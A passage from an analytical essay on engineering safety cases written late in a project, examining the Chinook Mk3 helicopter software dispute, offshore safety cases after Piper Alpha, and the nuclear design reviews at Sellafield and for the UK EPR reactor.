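Suppose, for example, that the routine for calculating the angle of bank shares memory with the radar routine. An analyst then has to study the two together, and with hundreds of such links the work becomes unmanageable. Programmers who know that somebody will analyse their code can keep the routines separate and write down what each one assumes. To do this in a finished program, they would have to rewrite much of it and test the new version.

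This problem goes beyond the drawbacks of writing a safety case late that Kelly listed, such as weaker arguments and forgotten reasons. A determined buyer may still be able to purchase documents that a supplier has kept, but cannot purchase a checkable form of the software if the programmers never wrote one.

### Why test flights could not fill the gap

Testing finds faults, and any safety case for the cockpit would have included it. But showing that a dangerous fault is very rare is difficult because it takes so much testing.

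Suppose that a misleading display on the Mk3 may occur no more than once in a million hours. As in the Nimrod calculation, showing this would take three million hours without a failure. If each of the eight helicopters flew 400 hours a year, that would take:

3,000,000 ÷ (8 × 400) ≈ 940 years

One year of faultless flying would support a claim of about one failure per thousand hours, which is far too weak for an instrument that pilots rely on when flying in cloud.

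Engineers can run software faster on a laboratory rig, but then they have to choose its inputs. A program that reads only 40 on/off signals can receive 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, trying each one once would take 35 years, even without varying the order or timing of the signals. A software error appears every time its particular conditions occur, but only then, so a long run of successful tests provides little evidence about conditions that nobody tried.

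### Clear skies only

The Ministry let pilots fly the Mk3 by day or night as long as they stayed above 500 feet, kept clear of cloud, and could control the aircraft by looking outside, without relying on the flight displays. These limits made the missing evidence much less important, because a wrong display is less dangerous to a pilot who can see the horizon.

The helicopters' use was so restricted that they were useful only for limited trials. Trial flights under these restrictions could provide little experience of the conditions that worried the assessors.

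The Independent reported in 2008 that the helicopters were sitting in air-conditioned hangars in Wiltshire. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Chinook HC3s* wrote in December 2006 that they had not flown since 2005.

Even with complete software evidence, the Mk3 would have fallen short of what the special forces had asked for. The Ministry had listed 100 essential elements for the helicopters, but the contract provided only 55. For most of the other 45, the Ministry could find no record of why nobody had ordered them, though lack of money seems to have been a large part of the reason.

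### Twelve options and a return to the old cockpit

The government's reply to the committee, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), records that the Ministry looked at twelve options after delivery and studied four in detail. Analysing the existing code was the most direct way to get the missing evidence, but it carried the risk of failure that Bourn described. Scrapping the aircraft was also possible. Kevin Tebbit, the Ministry's most senior civil servant, told MPs that the eight might be used for spare parts. According to Computer Weekly's *MoD may write off £200m Chinook helicopters*, that would have meant writing off more than £200 million.

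According to ministerial answers copied into the forum thread *Whatever happened to the Chinook HC 3s?*, the Americans approached Britain about buying the Mk3s, and Britain would have bought the MH-47G, a special forces Chinook, in return. The discussions stayed informal, and the Americans decided against the deal.

Bourn estimated in April 2004 that an extra £127 million would bring the helicopters broadly up to the standard of the existing fleet by mid-2007. In June the Ministry chose a more ambitious project called Fix to Field, meant to make them airworthy and fit for special operations. According to the 2006 forum post, this meant installing a different digital cockpit, made by Thales. The first full price was unaffordable, and the negotiations to reduce it dragged on.

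Britain then began sending more troops to Afghanistan, and commanders needed helicopters quickly. In March 2007 the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, cancelled Fix to Field and had the eight converted to the simpler Mk2 standard, a project called Reversion. The Public Accounts Committee complained that the Ministry had changed its plan within days and without consulting Boeing, and that the estimated cost then rose by 70 per cent. The Ministry replied that it had enough analysis for a decision in principle, and that asking Boeing would have endangered Fix to Field before anyone had decided to drop it.

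The Ministry never showed that the hybrid cockpit was safe, and instead replaced it with one it already knew how to approve. Six Chinooks from the same 1995 order had kept the Mk2a standard and had flown satisfactorily since delivery.

The National Audit Office's *Performance of the Ministry of Defence 2007-08* (2008) gives the costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Original purchase | £259 million |
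| Package for flying at night | £32 million |
| Fix to Field, spent before cancellation | £17 million |
| Reversion, as estimated in 2008 | £113 million |
| Total | £421 million |

The total is about 63 per cent more than the purchase price. Finishing Fix to Field would have cost another £215 million, and the first airworthy helicopter would not have arrived until 2011–12. The auditors still called the abandoned plan "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", FlightGlobal reported.

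Some of the extra spending had causes other than the missing software evidence. FlightGlobal describes the night-flying package as interim work on the existing fleet, which was standing in for the Mk3s. The late discovery explains why the Mk3s needed altering, but the last three years of delay came largely from how the Ministry handled the alterations. On Bourn's figures, it could have had usable helicopters in mid-2007 for £127 million. Instead, it spent £17 million on Fix to Field and then expected to pay £113 million for Reversion, a total of £130 million, to have them in 2009 and 2010.

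A converted Mk3 first flew on 6 June 2009, according to Boeing (2009). When the type joined the RAF, eight years late, the new Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, admitted that it had "not been our finest hour" (Shephard Media, *Mk3 Chinook joins the ranks, finally*).

### A refusal in place of a false approval

Both assessments came late, but the Nimrod was already in service when its safety case was written, so it kept flying unless somebody found a reason to stop it. The Mk3 was new to the RAF, and the people who wanted to use it had to show that it was airworthy before it could enter service. Missing evidence therefore kept the Mk3 out of service, though it had not been enough to stop the Nimrod flying.

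That burden does not guarantee a refusal. In 1993 the contractor EDS-Scicon abandoned its review of the engine control software of the earlier Chinook Mk2 after finding 485 anomalies in less than a fifth of the code. The RAF approved the system for service a few months later, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. Officials at Boscombe Down, the Ministry's aircraft test centre, also condemned the software that year, in memos that Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) made public. An anomaly need not be dangerous, so the count alone does not show that the engines were unsafe. But the Mk2 went into service even though its reviewers had the code and strong reasons for concern.

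Refusing to clear the Mk3 cost money, caused delay and moved risk elsewhere. The committee found that British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. Special forces flew Mk2s with an added night-vision package that made the aircraft harder to handle, and commanders rated it a key safety risk. The Ministry disputed part of this, saying that helicopter numbers had matched commanders' needs until mid-2006. Still, a safety case for the Mk3 alone would not have included the danger to soldiers who travelled by road because the aircraft was grounded.

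### Whether the standard was at fault

The Mk3 may have been safe. The official accounts report that evidence about the cockpit software was missing, but they do not identify a dangerous fault in it. The Dutch were flying related equipment, and Boeing had built what Britain ordered. If so, the Ministry grounded eight safe helicopters because its rules required one particular kind of proof.

The Public Accounts Committee gave this view some support. Besides criticising the contract, it recommended that the Ministry take account of other countries' safety records with similar software and equipment. The Ministry changed its approvals process to allow this if the foreign authority has already certified the system and can demonstrate its own competence. The safety case must also address any differences in where and how British forces will use the equipment.

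Even the revised rule would probably not have cleared the Mk3 without further work. Dutch flying hours are evidence about the Dutch cockpit, but much weaker evidence that the same displays behave correctly when connected to different instruments, and that connection was the new part of the British design. A more flexible standard might have let engineers concentrate on the connection and accept the rest on its record, which would have reduced the work but still required information from the suppliers.

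A fault in the standard does not excuse the Ministry for addressing the problem so late either. The Ministry was both the customer and the author of the standards. If it thought their requirements were excessive, it could have agreed on another form of evidence before signing the contract, or paid for the Dutch cockpit. By the time the helicopters arrived, it had to choose between an uncertain analysis and an expensive conversion.

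The Ministry has since promised not to place contracts until it has arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It also counts a refusal of access against a bidder. Getting information in time is still a concern. In *Chinook Helicopters*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2025) links the certification risk on Britain's next Chinooks to whether information is shared in time.

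## North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha: late safety cases backed by a power to stop production

Many North Sea oil and gas platforms had already been producing for ten or twenty years when the government first asked their operators for safety cases, whereas the Ministry of Defence kept the Chinook Mk3 out of service before the RAF had come to rely on it. The law set a date after which no platform could operate unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

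### Why Lord Cullen asked for safety cases

On 6 July 1988, condensate, a light and flammable liquid, leaked from a pump on the Piper Alpha platform that workers had restarted after maintenance. The vapour exploded, fire destroyed the platform and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of its recommendations.

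Until then, the Department of Energy had enforced the older kind of detailed rules offshore. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules gave companies little reason to look for dangers peculiar to their own platforms. Chemical plants on land had been sending safety reports to their regulator under 1984 regulations that did not apply offshore.

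Lord Cullen wanted each operator to demonstrate that its platform was safe to run, and the regulator to accept or reject the demonstration. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, defended the power to reject. He headed the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which took over offshore safety in 1991. He thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not judge it. He also argued that people on a platform needed extra assurance because they work in isolation and an accident there can escalate quickly.

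HSE needed many more people to judge the cases. Barrell reports that the division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, with a target of 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the division's yearly budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

### Two deadlines for existing platforms

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993. They covered mobile drilling rigs and floating accommodation as well as fixed platforms. Operators had until 30 November 1993 to submit a case for each existing installation, and could keep working while HSE assessed it. After 30 November 1995, it was an offence to operate without an accepted case.

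Each safety case had to show that the operator had taken, or would take, measures to reduce the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. Operators of old platforms could therefore submit a case that listed repairs they had not yet made. For fixed platforms already in use, the regulations specifically required details of planned remedial work.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) received 216 safety cases for existing installations by the first deadline, according to its 1995 report *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* puts the number at 215, including designs, and reports that one from Norway arrived a day late.

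By the end of March 1995 HSE had accepted only 89 safety cases. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), written by an HSE inspector, gives a total of 225 by the final deadline. On these figures, HSE accepted about 136 cases in the last eight months. The deadline put pressure on HSE as well as on the operators, because if HSE had not finished assessing a case in time, it would have been illegal to run the platform even if its owner had done everything required.

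HSE did not refuse any cases. This could mean that it was too lenient, or that operators gave way before it had to refuse. Baily supports the second explanation, reporting that HSE accepted many cases only after the operators had committed to major improvement programmes.

HSE also used the threat of refusal, according to the assessment records. When assessors could not settle a concern informally, they sent the operator an "issue note". By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on matters the operator had to resolve before acceptance and 575 on matters that might prevent it. Operators had resolved all but 43 of these.

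HSE told the owner of a floating drilling rig that its safety case had not shown the risks to people were tolerable, and that there was no commitment to upgrade the rig. The owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. A late safety case could therefore end the use of a finished installation, at least in British waters.

### New platforms at the design stage

The operator of a new fixed platform had to send HSE a safety case for the platform's design, and later another for its operation. The design case included layout diagrams, the intended location, the largest number of people expected on board, the systems for controlling wells and detecting fire, and the planned construction methods. Barrell wanted submissions early enough for HSE and the operator to talk before anyone took "irrevocable decisions".

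This did not work well at first. By March 1995 HSE had received 13 design cases, some too late for its comments to have much effect. A few of the projects were already well advanced when the regulations came into force. But HSE also identified a lasting difficulty, that "a detailed submission is almost inevitably a late one". By the time engineers have calculated the heat on every wall, the operator has probably ordered the steel. If the operator submits a sketch while the walls can still be moved, HSE can comment only in general terms.

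*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the design safety case with a design notification. The operator must send this to HSE before submitting its development plan for the field, and early enough to take account of HSE's points in the design. Later amendments relaxed the original requirement to resubmit each operating case every three years.

The current rules, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, took effect on 19 July 2015. They added the requirements of a European Union directive to the 2005 regime, as HSE explains in its review of them. A joint authority of HSE and the Secretary of State now accepts safety cases. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* describes a notification early in the design, followed by a safety case before the platform operates.

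The authority can therefore veto a platform only at the second step, when it is ready to produce. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 rules had the same weakness, since nobody outside a project could block it until there was hardware to test. An offshore operator who ignores the authority's comments on a design still takes a financial risk, because the authority will later decide whether the finished platform may start work.

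### What the money bought

HSE's 1995 evaluation combined two studies by its own staff with three by Aberdeen University. For the study of costs, the university's researchers approached 16 oil and gas companies and five drilling companies, and got usable figures from 19 of the 21. The companies reported this spending for 1992 to 1995, some of it still planned:

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Temporary refuges | 201.7 |
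| Moving or separating living quarters | 120.5 |
| Shutdown and isolation valves | 77.5 |
| Gas detection | 69.7 |
| Fire protection | 42.0 |
| Evacuation, escape and rescue | 27.9 |
| Other changes to installations | 240.3 |
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 |
| Safety management, training and sundries | 57.0 |
| Total | 971.0 |

About 80 per cent of the money went on physical changes and 14 per cent on preparing the cases. A temporary refuge is a protected area where the crew can shelter during a fire while they organise their escape.

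The companies even moved the living quarters on some installations away from danger. But they spent nothing on relocating risers, the pipes that carry oil and gas between the seabed and the platform, presumably because moving a riser on a working platform means stopping the flow and rebuilding part of the structure. While a platform is still being designed, moving a riser only requires changing the drawings.

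HSE also lists changes that followed from its assessors' questions. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating production platform. Another agreed to add heat protection to the routes between a rig's refuge and its lifeboats, and a third brought safety work forward by up to a year. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

In a limited sample of cases, only about 10 per cent of the issue notes produced a tangible improvement, meaning an engineering change or a significant change in management. Another 45 per cent led the operator to clarify the argument, and the remaining 45 per cent to supply more information. HSE argues that its indirect influence may have been at least as great, because operators who expected close scrutiny proposed improvements before anyone asked. This is plausible, but HSE had no way to measure it.

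### Changes that other rules already required

Between 1988 and 1992, before the safety case regulations came into force, the same 19 companies spent £878 million on safety measures connected with Piper Alpha and the inquiry. More than half of this, £465 million, paid for emergency shutdown valves, which cut off the flow through a pipeline. Separate regulations had made these valves compulsory in 1989, so they cannot be credited to the safety cases.

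The researchers scaled their figures up to the whole industry and estimated that it spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion from 1988 to 1995, in 1995 prices. They attributed about half of this, £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion, to the safety case regulations. The companies warned that the spending was difficult to divide, because they had often acted on Lord Cullen's recommendations before these became law. The table above also includes £77.5 million for valves, some of which may belong with the earlier rules.

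Lord Cullen had recommended refuges, and the new regulations dealt with them specifically, so operators did not need to analyse their platforms to learn that people might need shelter. The analysis helped them decide where to put the refuge and how long it had to withstand a fire. Much of the spending on refuges therefore resulted from a requirement that the government could have imposed without asking for safety cases.

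The researchers also interviewed 78 managers between February and April 1995. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. One manager called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence". Most managers thought the changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more than the new equipment, which makes the effect of the safety cases even harder to isolate.

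### A predicted fall in deaths

HSE's staff found 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after the planned work. They combined the yearly risk to one person with the number of people exposed, counting twice the number on board to include those on leave ashore. One steel platform, which began producing in 1978, had 155 people on board, so 310 were exposed. The expected deaths per year were:

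Before: 310 × 3.9 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.2

After: 310 × 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.26

Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. For the other ten, the same method gives a fall of just over half, from about 0.9 a year to 0.4.

These figures are predictions that the operators and their contractors calculated when much of the work was still to be done. HSE warned that other regulations and commercial decisions had probably contributed, since the owners of the three old platforms were already modifying them, partly for business reasons. A year later, Baily cited the same study as an estimate that risk "had been reduced" by about 70 per cent through the safety case regime. This wording presents the predicted reduction as already achieved and omits the other probable causes.

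The newest platform in the sample began producing in 1993, and HSE thought its designers had probably started work after Piper Alpha, while officials were developing the regulations. Its predicted risk still fell by 60 per cent, so designing a platform with the disaster in mind had evidently not removed every risk worth reducing. One small platform that people visited only for maintenance showed no improvement.

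### Cases written for the regulator

Many of the managers found the process too bureaucratic. One complained of having to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned the researchers' questionnaires, 72 per cent felt more confident about safety because every installation would need an accepted case. But few had helped prepare one, and more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for writing them.

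Baily describes safety cases that onshore project teams wrote with many outside consultants, who left once HSE had accepted the cases. These were often too technical for the crew to connect with their daily work, and practice offshore could easily come to differ from what the operator had promised. Inspectors had already used their legal powers to make an operator keep a promise to pass on essential information about controlling hazards.

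Sources outside HSE make similar complaints. *Deepwater aftermath*, by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, lists excessive complexity, too much reliance on risk calculations and too little workforce involvement among the early difficulties. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Woolfson argues that deregulation made it hard for the new safety culture to take root. He also relays a report that 11 important safety valves failed to operate properly when a platform was shut down.

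HSE later paid for an outside study, AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999). According to TÜV Rheinland, most people with a stake in the industry felt the new legal framework had helped. Their opinion is useful evidence of whether the regime was workable, but not of how many accidents it prevented.

### Gas leaks from 1995 to 2011

Piper Alpha began with a leak, so the number of oil and gas leaks is a more direct measure of danger than spending or opinion. Acheampong and colleagues analysed those that operators reported between 1995 and 2011. Their statistical model allowed for the number of installations and for their type, age, location and depth of water. They found that leaks fell by about 3.2 per cent a year. Over the 16 years after 1995 this adds up to:

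1 − 0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.41

The researchers take this fall of about 41 per cent as a sign that the safety case regime worked, but the evidence is weak. Their data begin in 1995, when most platforms had already had a safety case for over a year, so they could not compare leaks before and after the regulations. Once they added the price of oil to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. They also had no figures for what operators spent on maintenance.

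The timing of the fall also makes it harder to credit the first safety cases. When the researchers estimated each year separately, the leak rate in 2004 was about 3 per cent above the 1995 level. The clear drop came in 2008 and 2009, when the rate was about 40 per cent below the 1995 level. The estimate for 2011 was almost five times the 1995 level, which fits badly with a steady decline. If the first safety cases had greatly reduced leaks, some of the effect should have appeared in the late 1990s, unless it happened before the data begin.

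Leak figures also cannot be used to measure the value of the refuges, because a refuge does not stop gas escaping. It may save the crew if the gas catches fire, but major fires are rare, so it would take many years to learn from accident records whether the £202 million was well spent.

### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

British nuclear site licences require operators to review their safety cases periodically, even if nothing has gone wrong. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, sets ten years as the longest normal interval. The operator must compare the plant with current national and international standards rather than rely only on the rules in force when it was built. The operator also checks whether the safety case still describes the plant correctly, looks for ageing, and judges whether the plant can run safely until the next review.

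If the plant falls short of a modern standard, the operator should identify both temporary precautions and a permanent improvement. For example, an old plant might have its main and reserve cooling pumps in one room, where a single fire could disable both. A modern designer would put them in separate rooms. The old plant's operator might post a fire watch at once and build a fire-resistant wall during the next shutdown. The operator does not always have to rebuild, because an improvement is required only if it is reasonably practicable.

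ONR expects the operator to act immediately on a major shortfall, without waiting to finish the review. If the operator cannot show that the plant will be safe for the whole of the next period, it needs a safety case for a shorter period and a plan to shut down by a fixed date. In the meantime, it should consider restricting how it runs the plant.

The drilling rig that left British waters is a documented offshore example of the same outcome. In both industries, the operator of an old installation has to justify keeping it running, and the result may be that it stops. The nuclear rule also addresses a weakness of relying on a single late safety case, since standards, equipment and staff keep changing after the regulator accepts it.

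### Why operators acted on late cases

The power to stop production changed what it cost an operator to do nothing. Take an imaginary platform that produces 30,000 barrels of oil a day and sells them at $15 each. A month's closure would hold up sales worth:

30,000 × 15 × 30 = $13.5 million

The most expensive change prompted by HSE's questions cost about £8 million (roughly $12 million at the time). A closure only delays income, because the oil stays in the ground, but that delay still gives an operator good reason to make the change. The threat of closure is weaker for an installation that earns little, whose owner may prefer to move it elsewhere.

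The threat to stop production also depended on having somebody able to judge the safety case. HSE had specialist staff who asked about particular pumps, moorings and escape routes. On the Nimrod, the independent adviser approved the safety case without reading the reports, and the aircraft could keep flying whatever the reports contained. A power to refuse the safety case would not have helped much unless somebody had also read the reports.

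Baily explains that operators did not have time to complete every improvement by November 1995, so HSE accepted many cases with much of the work unfinished, on the strength of a continuing programme. Within a year, oil companies trying to cut costs were reconsidering measures that had seemed worthwhile when they wrote the cases. Some of the alternatives they proposed may have been just as good. But HSE could no longer insist on the original measures by withholding acceptance, which would have been the simplest way.

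The regulations also made it an offence not to comply with an accepted safety case. An operator's promise to fit fire protection was therefore legally binding, but enforcing it required someone to go offshore and check. HSE drew up a rolling three-year inspection plan for each installation, which its inspectors used to check whether operators had done what they had promised.

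## Two nuclear projects whose designs changed: a Sellafield plant and the UK EPR reactor

Most offshore operators wrote their first safety cases for platforms that were already producing oil and gas. On two British nuclear projects, safety specialists examined the designs before the plants were built, and engineers changed them as a result. One was a plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England. The other is the UK EPR, the British version of a French reactor, which the energy company EDF is building at Hinkley Point C in Somerset.

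### Three attempts at a Sellafield plant

BNFL, the company that then ran Sellafield, at first designed its Alpha Reduction Plant "more or less independently" of the safety case. Engineers developed the design into a firm proposal before passing it to the Safety Department, which found hazards so serious that nobody could have written a convincing safety case. The engineers redesigned the plant at great expense, but they again produced a firm proposal before considering the safety case, and the new design had different but still significant problems. BNFL got a design it could defend only when it included the needs of the safety case in the design requirements.

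Kelly tells this story to illustrate the costs of writing a safety case late, and it does show that redesign is expensive. But it doesn't support the idea that a late safety case can only justify what already exists, because BNFL's safety specialists twice stopped a design that its engineers had thought ready. It helped that, as far as Kelly's account shows, nobody had started building, so BNFL had to pay for new drawings but did not have to demolish anything.

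Kelly describes this case in only one paragraph and gives no dates, costs or description of the hazards. His source is *Safety as a Design Tool*, a 1996 conference paper by R. J. Cullen (not the Lord Cullen who led the Piper Alpha inquiry). The reference number in Kelly's text mistakenly points to Kelly's own thesis. He calls the successful version the "third re-design" but describes only two designs before it, so he may mean the third design.

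Experience may also explain BNFL's eventual success. By the third attempt, its engineers had two failed designs to learn from and knew which hazards they had to remove. They might have done better even if they had left the safety case until last again. To separate the effect of experience from that of considering the safety case early, somebody would have to compare plants whose first designs took account of the safety case with plants whose first designs did not, and Kelly has only this one plant.

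### How a nuclear safety case grows

Nuclear companies now normally write the safety case in stages. In the guide that ONR issued to its inspectors in June 2026, the typical stages up to operation are as follows:

| Stage | Usual name of the safety case | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety report | It knows the main hazards, and its approach to controlling them could work |
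| Before construction | Pre-construction safety report | The detailed design meets the safety objectives |
| Before operation | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety reports | The finished plant meets the safety criteria, and all important safety systems work |
| Operation | Station safety case | The plant is safe to run within stated limits, with the necessary maintenance and training |

The first three stages roughly match the preliminary, interim and operational safety cases of the defence scheme. Companies often split the third stage in two, testing the plant first without radioactive material and then with it. They also write safety cases for the period after shutdown, for decommissioning and for clearing the site.

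The company proposes the stages, and ONR does not fix how many there must be. ONR may then set a hold point wherever it wants more confidence before work continues. The start of construction is an obvious hold point because pouring concrete fixes the layout. By then ONR wants to know that the structure will perform its safety functions and that the layout does not rule out safe operation. The company can carry an unresolved issue into the next stage if it justifies doing so and has a plan to resolve it.

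To use a hold point well, inspectors have to judge which questions will be expensive to reopen. For example, the design of a wall between two pumps has to be right before anyone builds it, while the pumps' maintenance schedule can be settled later.

Under ONR's new guide, inspectors should expect a safety case, ideally, to develop in step with the design, but a different approach is allowed when the design already exists. The guide it replaced, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), allowed a project with an established design to skip the preliminary safety case. An imported reactor usually has an established design because its designers have already chosen the main systems, often to satisfy another country's regulator.

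British regulators examine such reactors through generic design assessment, in which the designers submit a reactor design before anyone has a licence to build it on a particular site. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) explains that assessors of the EPR looked first at the claims in the safety case, then at the arguments behind them and finally at the evidence. They checked samples, because they could not read everything. They raised small points as queries and larger ones as observations. Their most serious objection was a Regulatory Issue, which could prevent them from accepting the design.

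### One reactor, early and late

EDF and the reactor manufacturer Areva took the EPR through this process between 2008 and 2012. For most of that time the regulator was HSE, whose nuclear directorate became ONR in April 2011.

The companies began with a mainly conceptual description of the control systems. They then asked for an assessment based on Flamanville 3, an EPR already under construction in France. According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the control architecture they submitted for Britain was therefore identical to the French one.

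The safety case therefore came early in the British plant's development but late in the reactor type's. Nobody had begun building reactors at Hinkley Point C, so engineers could still change the drawings. But EDF had frozen the Flamanville design in 2008, with the main choices already made. It also had a commercial reason to keep them, since an identical reactor would need far fewer new drawings, tests and suppliers.

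### Two computer systems with a common origin

A reactor's control systems keep it running under normal conditions, and its protection systems shut it down if conditions go beyond normal limits. The two need to be independent so that a fault the protection systems should guard against doesn't also disable them.

HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), a letter dated 16 April, formally raised the objection with the companies. The EPR relied on two computer platforms originally developed by the same company. One ran the main protection system, and the other ran most of the ordinary controls and provided backup protection.

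The two platforms had many connections, and systems of a lower safety class could send signals that affected systems of a higher class. British practice was to allow online communication only from higher-class systems to lower-class ones, so that a fault in an ordinary control computer could not affect the system meant to respond to it. The control room also lacked displays and manual controls of the highest safety class.

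HSE doubted the reliability figures too. EDF and Areva claimed that the main protection system would fail no more than once in 100,000 demands, and the backup no more than once in 10,000. Together, they would fail once in a billion:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

Nuclear standards normally set 10⁻⁴ as the limit for such a claim, and the main system's figure was ten times lower. At Sizewell B, which paired its computer with a separate system built from simpler hardware, the corresponding claim for the most frequent faults was 10⁻⁷. EDF and Areva were claiming a hundred times more reliability from two computers. As far as HSE knew, the developers of the backup platform had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

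As with the two brake control units, this holds only if the failures are independent, and programs with a common origin may contain the same error.

When EDF and Areva tried more modest figures in their claims, the estimated risk from the reactor came close to or exceeded HSE's basic safety levels. They could not fix the safety case by rewriting it, because the reactor itself lacked something that a credible argument needed.

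HSE had already suggested adding a backup protection system built from hardware, without software. Olkiluoto 3, the EPR under construction in Finland, had one. HSE took this as a sign that the measure was reasonably practicable, since another company was already paying for it.

The Finnish regulator, STUK, had first raised questions about the control systems in December 2008, and the French regulator, ASN, did so in October 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. STUK, ASN and the British regulator, HSE, then made their concerns public in their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They wrote that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" and that the companies had agreed to change it.

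Areva replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR. The regulators had objected that the design made it too hard to show that a single error could not make both systems fail. They had not reported a specific dangerous error in the software, and the official accounts of the Chinook Mk3 do not identify one in its software either.

### A backup without software

EDF and Areva agreed to add a hard-wired system that would protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed. They also agreed to make network communication from the main protection system one-way, justifying any exceptions individually, and to provide displays and manual controls of the highest class. Finally, they lowered their claims for the computers. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) gives the old and new figures for the probability that each system fails when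 the reactor needs it:

| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection platform | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second computer platform | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Hard-wired backup | Not in the design | 10⁻³ |
| All systems together, if independent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The total is the same, so on paper the new system improved nothing. Its value appears when the computers share faults. Imagine that one failure in a hundred of the main platform also disables the second. In the original design, the chance of losing all protection rises to about:

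0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

That is a hundred times the claimed figure. In the revised design, the chance of losing both computer platforms is:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

The hard-wired system would have to fail as well, so the chance of losing all three systems is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the claimed figure. This calculation still assumes that the hard-wired system shares no faults with the computers. It has no software, so it can't repeat a programming error, but all three systems could depend on the same sensor equipment, or on the same modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. EDF and Areva later proposed using different types of these parts too.

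HSE closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, 19 months after raising it. HSE said in a letter quoted in World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* that the companies had dealt with "the majority of the key actions". It moved the remaining actions to a lower-level observation, which did not necessarily threaten acceptance of the design.

The companies had promised the hard-wired system but had not supplied details of its design, so in November 2011 ONR made those details one of several matters to settle before it would agree to any construction important to nuclear safety. EDF and Areva responded with a safety case for the new system and a set of documents on how the three systems differed. ONR's assessor found that the first of these documents did not give the criteria for judging the differences, and the companies revised it. ONR accepted the generic design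 in 2012 and published its final assessment of the control systems in March 2013.

Even then, nobody had done the detailed design. ONR therefore linked its remaining findings to later stages of the project. For example, EDF had to define exactly which system performed which function before the equipment arrived on site, and update the safety report before loading fuel. Offshore, HSE had found that detailed design submissions almost always come late. For the EPR, ONR settled the architecture while it could still be changed and left much of the detail until there was something to inspect.

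### The same objection in three countries

At Flamanville 3, EDF instead duplicated some safety functions between the two existing systems, without adding a hard-wired system. *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (ONR, 2024) explains that EDF did this because the French design was further advanced when the three regulators published their joint statement.

The three EPRs allow an unusually direct comparison because the reactors and the objections were so similar. EDF could add a whole new system in Britain, where nothing had been built, but in France, where the reactor was already under construction, it rearranged the systems it had. Olkiluoto 3 was also under construction, but its design already included a hard-wired backup, apparently after a review by STUK. The options seem to have depended less on whether construction had started than on whether someone had raised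 the issue before engineers settled the control systems.

It's hard to say whether the French solution is less safe. The regulators expected the different solutions to achieve equally high levels of safety. ONR now says that hard-wired systems also resist cyber-attack, which two computer systems presumably cannot do as well. But ONR recognised this benefit only in the decade after it accepted the design, so the 2009 objection was not based on it.

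ONR also challenged the EPR's spent fuel pool, where water cools the used fuel. The design drew on long French experience, and the original safety case left out certain leaks on the grounds that the parts involved were too unlikely to fail. Kelly expected this kind of argument from people who have to defend an existing design. ONR required an analysis of what would happen if the parts did fail. It also asked about a major failure at the openings through which workers move fuel and reach the pool area, and the designers responded by adding second barriers.

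An early objection did not always lead to an early decision. During the generic assessment, ONR asked about the fibrous insulation around the main reactor components. A burst coolant pipe could tear it loose, and the fibres might clog filters and reduce the flow of cooling water to the fuel. Sizewell B largely avoided the problem by using metal foil insulation. EDF and Areva had done many tests and expected to resolve the matter, but they did not show why their choice reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

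After the assessment, EDF's subsidiary NNB GenCo decided to replace almost all the fibre at Hinkley Point C with metal. It did not submit the formal design change until 2020, about seven years later, and gave ONR no reason for the delay. Metal insulation takes up more room, so engineers had to rearrange other equipment. They also had to retest pumps, because the results from Flamanville no longer applied.

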